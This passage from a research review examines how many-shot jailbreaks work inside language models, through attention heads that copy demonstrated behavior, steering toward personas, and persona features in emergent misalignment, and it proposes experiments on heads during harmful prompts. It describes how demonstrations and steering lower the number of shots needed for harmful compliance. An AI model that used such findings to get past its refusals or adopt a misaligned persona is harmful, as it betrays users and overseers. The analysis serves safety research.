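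### Heads that copy false answers

Examining attention heads is a more specific way to trace what a model takes from its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models come to repeat false labels. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations of a classification task, with labels either all correct or all consistently swapped. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and most had no instruction tuning.

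The researchers applied the model's final decoding step to its activations in the middle layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and false demonstrations. At a certain depth, the two accuracies diverged sharply, and false demonstrations lowered accuracy in the remaining layers. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Removing all the layers after the sixteenth raised its accuracy after false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy after correct ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

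The late attention heads were largely responsible. In one toy task, the model sorted words into plants, sports and animals after seeing demonstrations that labeled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the next word was "beet", certain heads attended to the label "sport" after the other vegetables and made the model more likely to repeat it. The researchers picked the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy task and disabled them on 14 real datasets. This narrowed the gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average. Disabling five random heads made little difference.

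This is the clearest internal evidence for the view that demonstrations teach the behavior anew, since the false labeling rule was in the prompt and the heads carried it to the answer. If similar heads drive a many-shot jailbreak, the model doesn't need a surviving habit of answering harmful requests. It could copy that behavior from the invented assistant in the prompt, while its older tendency to refuse remains intact in earlier layers.

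But copying can explain only part of a harmful answer, because a head can't copy correct details that appear nowhere in the prompt. It can copy a label, a rude word or an agreeable opening, and Llama 3.1 8B readily copied openings in Dai and Patel's mixed-demonstration experiments. A copied opening might itself trigger a latent behavior, so copying heads are also compatible with revival.

Some heads seem to transfer a rule instead of a word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt is one too high, and identified what it calls function induction heads. According to the paper, disabling these heads to make a model more truthful could also damage useful abilities, because they contribute to decoding ciphers and adding in base 8. Disabling heads to prevent jailbreaks carries the same risk, since the heads that pick up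 a harmful pattern from a prompt may also pick up useful ones.

### Separate heads for recognizing and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. They tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, using prompts with eight demonstrations. None of their datasets contained harmful requests.

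They scored every head on its output at the last token, which we can call a. Each label word has its own vector w in the model, and together the label vectors span a small region of the activation space. The recognition score is the length of the part of a that lies in this region, so a head scores highly if it points the model towards the possible labels. The learning score is

average of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / recognition score

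where the average runs over the wrong labels. A head scores highly here if it favors the right label over the others.

In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores cut the share of answers that were any of the task's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. When the 3% with the highest learning scores were disabled instead, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels, but its accuracy fell by about 30 points. Disabling these learning heads had little effect when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn.

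Despite the heads' names, the experiments don't show that a jailbreak that depends on recognition heads revives latent behavior, or that one that depends on learning heads teaches new behavior. The recognition heads attended strongly to the labels in the demonstrations and overlapped heavily with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. A head that collects possible answers from the prompt could be just as useful for answers the model has never given before.

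The learning heads don't correspond neatly to new learning either. In one test, the researchers had models write short positive or negative film reviews without demonstrations, while steering them with the recorded output of either kind of head. The learning heads' output improved the reviews more, according to a language model that rated the reviews' sentiment and coherence. Harmful answers are also free text, so this result is probably a better guide to jailbreaks than the classification tasks are. But the models could already write positive reviews before they saw these prompts, so a "learning" head can evidently help bring out a familiar behavior.

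The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied widely. Researchers who wanted to disable recognition heads during a jailbreak might therefore be able to find them on harmless tasks first, but they would have to search for the learning heads again using the harmful demonstrations.

### Steering and demonstrations add up

Bigelow and colleagues intervened on a behavior much closer to a jailbreak. While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was adopting personas from many-shot prompts, they also steered it along a direction for the same persona. Their Bayesian formula has an extra term for this, which changes the prior:

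log posterior odds = b + a·m + g × N^h

Here m is the strength of the steering, and a measures how much the model responds to it. As before, b is the log prior odds and the last term is the evidence from N demonstrations. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N\* = [−(b + a·m) / g]^(1/h)

In the earlier example, h is one half and prior odds of 1 to 100 become even at 7 demonstrations. If steering towards the persona multiplies the prior odds by ten, the model needs only half as much evidence from the demonstrations, and their number falls to about 2. Steering away from the persona by the same amount raises the number to about 16. In the real experiments, the predicted crossing points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

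This fits the revival reading well because the model already had a direction for the persona, and moving along it could substitute for demonstrations. An attacker who could steer the model toward the persona would need fewer demonstrations, and a developer could raise the number needed by steering it away.

The result doesn't show that demonstrations act by moving the activations along that direction, though. The researchers fitted the formula to the model's answers, and two influences can add up in the answers even if they work through different parts of the network. One of their results suggests that the overlap is incomplete. They computed steering directions from prompts with several demonstrations and scaled them to the same length as those computed from a single question. If demonstrations only pushed the model further along the same direction, the two kinds should have worked equally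 well, but the ones from several demonstrations were weaker. The researchers can't yet explain why.

Steering and demonstrations also combined in a similar way on the task with permuted sentiment labels, which the model had to learn from the prompt. So a steering direction that works doesn't prove that the model learned the behavior in pretraining. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, had unpredictable effects when it was too strong, and had no clear effect in Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model.

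### Do prompts and fine-tuning use the same persona directions?

Several studies of emergent misalignment have found directions or features for bad characters. Of these, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* comes closest to comparing prompts with fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The "toxic persona" feature was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment.

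This feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data and, among jailbreak prompts, to those meant to change how the model represents the assistant's identity. Vetter and colleagues found a related pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and suppressed features tied to the assistant's identity. Steering single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's replies misaligned, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

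These results suggest that some prompts and some kinds of fine-tuning draw on characters learned in pretraining, which is consistent with the revival reading. But a persona jailbreak typically instructs the model explicitly to be someone else, while a many-shot prompt only shows an assistant answering. None of the works cited here measures a many-shot prompt and a fine-tuned model along the same persona direction.

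A comparison between many-shot prompting and fine-tuning would also have to specify the kind of fine-tuning, because the same examples can have opposite effects depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on code with hidden security flaws in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, made 3.4% of replies to unrelated questions misaligned. Full fine-tuning on identical data left the rate at 0.3%. The first method moved the activations towards a misaligned persona, and the second moved them away from it.

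Even low-rank training moved the model mostly in directions other than the persona direction. The cosine between the total shift and the persona direction was at most 0.17, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. At 0.17, the persona direction accounts for about 3% of the shift's squared length.

The persona direction still affected misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to another model that shared only its pretraining, 2.83% of that model's replies became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on an openly harmful dataset cut misaligned replies from 21% to 10%. However, steering a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%, so blocking one route to a behavior can evidently lead training to produce it by another.

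They also distinguished what they call erosion, in which the model drifts back towards its state before alignment training, from amplification, in which a particular persona becomes stronger. The two changes look alike in the model's behavior, but their directions were nearly at right angles. Erosion was large but occurred whether or not the model became broadly misaligned, while amplification was specific to misalignment. Measuring both during a many-shot prompt would improve on measuring drift away from refusal. Amplification without erosion would suggest that the prompt had activated a specific persona. Erosion alone would fit weakened refusal, though it could also mean that the base model's general tendency to continue any text had returned.

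Fine-tuning can also change more than a model's position along a direction. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a Qwen3 model played many personas, and fewer directions effectively distinguished them after the model was trained on insecure code. Merely shifting every persona towards a darker one would not have changed the number of directions. If a many-shot prompt made a model misbehave without reducing that number, the prompt's effect would only partly resemble that of fine-tuning.

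A third possible measure is the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other roles it can play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that personas differed mainly in how similar they were to the assistant, and tested whether limiting movement along this axis could reduce harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks. Applying the same limit during a many-shot attack would test whether the attack depends on the model moving away from its default assistant persona. If the model still gave harmful answers at the same rate, it would be complying while remaining the assistant by this measure.

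### The missing test on attention heads

No work cited here disables recognition heads or learning heads during a many-shot jailbreak and then measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. Either kind of head could contribute whether the demonstrations revive latent behavior or teach it anew, so to interpret such a test, researchers would first have to find out what each kind does for behaviors whose origin they know.

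They could fine-tune an open model to answer in riddles and then suppress the habit, so that demonstrations of riddles would very likely revive it. They could use prompts alone to teach the same model to end its answers with an invented word. By disabling different groups of heads, they would learn whether the two habits depend on different ones, and could then repeat the procedure with harmful demonstrations:

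| Heads that reduce harmful compliance when disabled | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mainly those needed for the riddles | The demonstrations revive a suppressed willingness to comply |
| Mainly those needed for the invented word | The demonstrations teach the model to comply |
| Those needed for both habits | The attack relies on general in-context learning, which either reading allows |
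| Neither group, while meaningless text of equal length also increases compliance | The long prompt weakens refusal |

If the riddles and the invented word depend on the same heads, this method can't separate the first two readings. That is a real possibility because the recognition heads overlap substantially with heads that copy.

The experiment would need a comparison with random heads, preferably from the same layers. The researchers should also check that the model still refuses harmful requests without demonstrations and still learns harmless tasks from them. Otherwise, a fall in harmful answers might only mean that they had broken the model. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing a head's output with its average value instead of zero, since zero may be far from anything the rest of the network normally receives.

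*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes the outputs of individual heads in a fine-tuned model, inserts them into the base model, and measures how far each one shifts the base model's activations along a misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tuned version. Researchers could likewise record each head's output during a many-shot attack and insert it while the same model processes the harmful request alone. If a few heads were enough to make the model comply, and they were in the same locations as the heads that fine-tuning changes, that would be direct evidence for the comparison between long prompts and fine-tuning.
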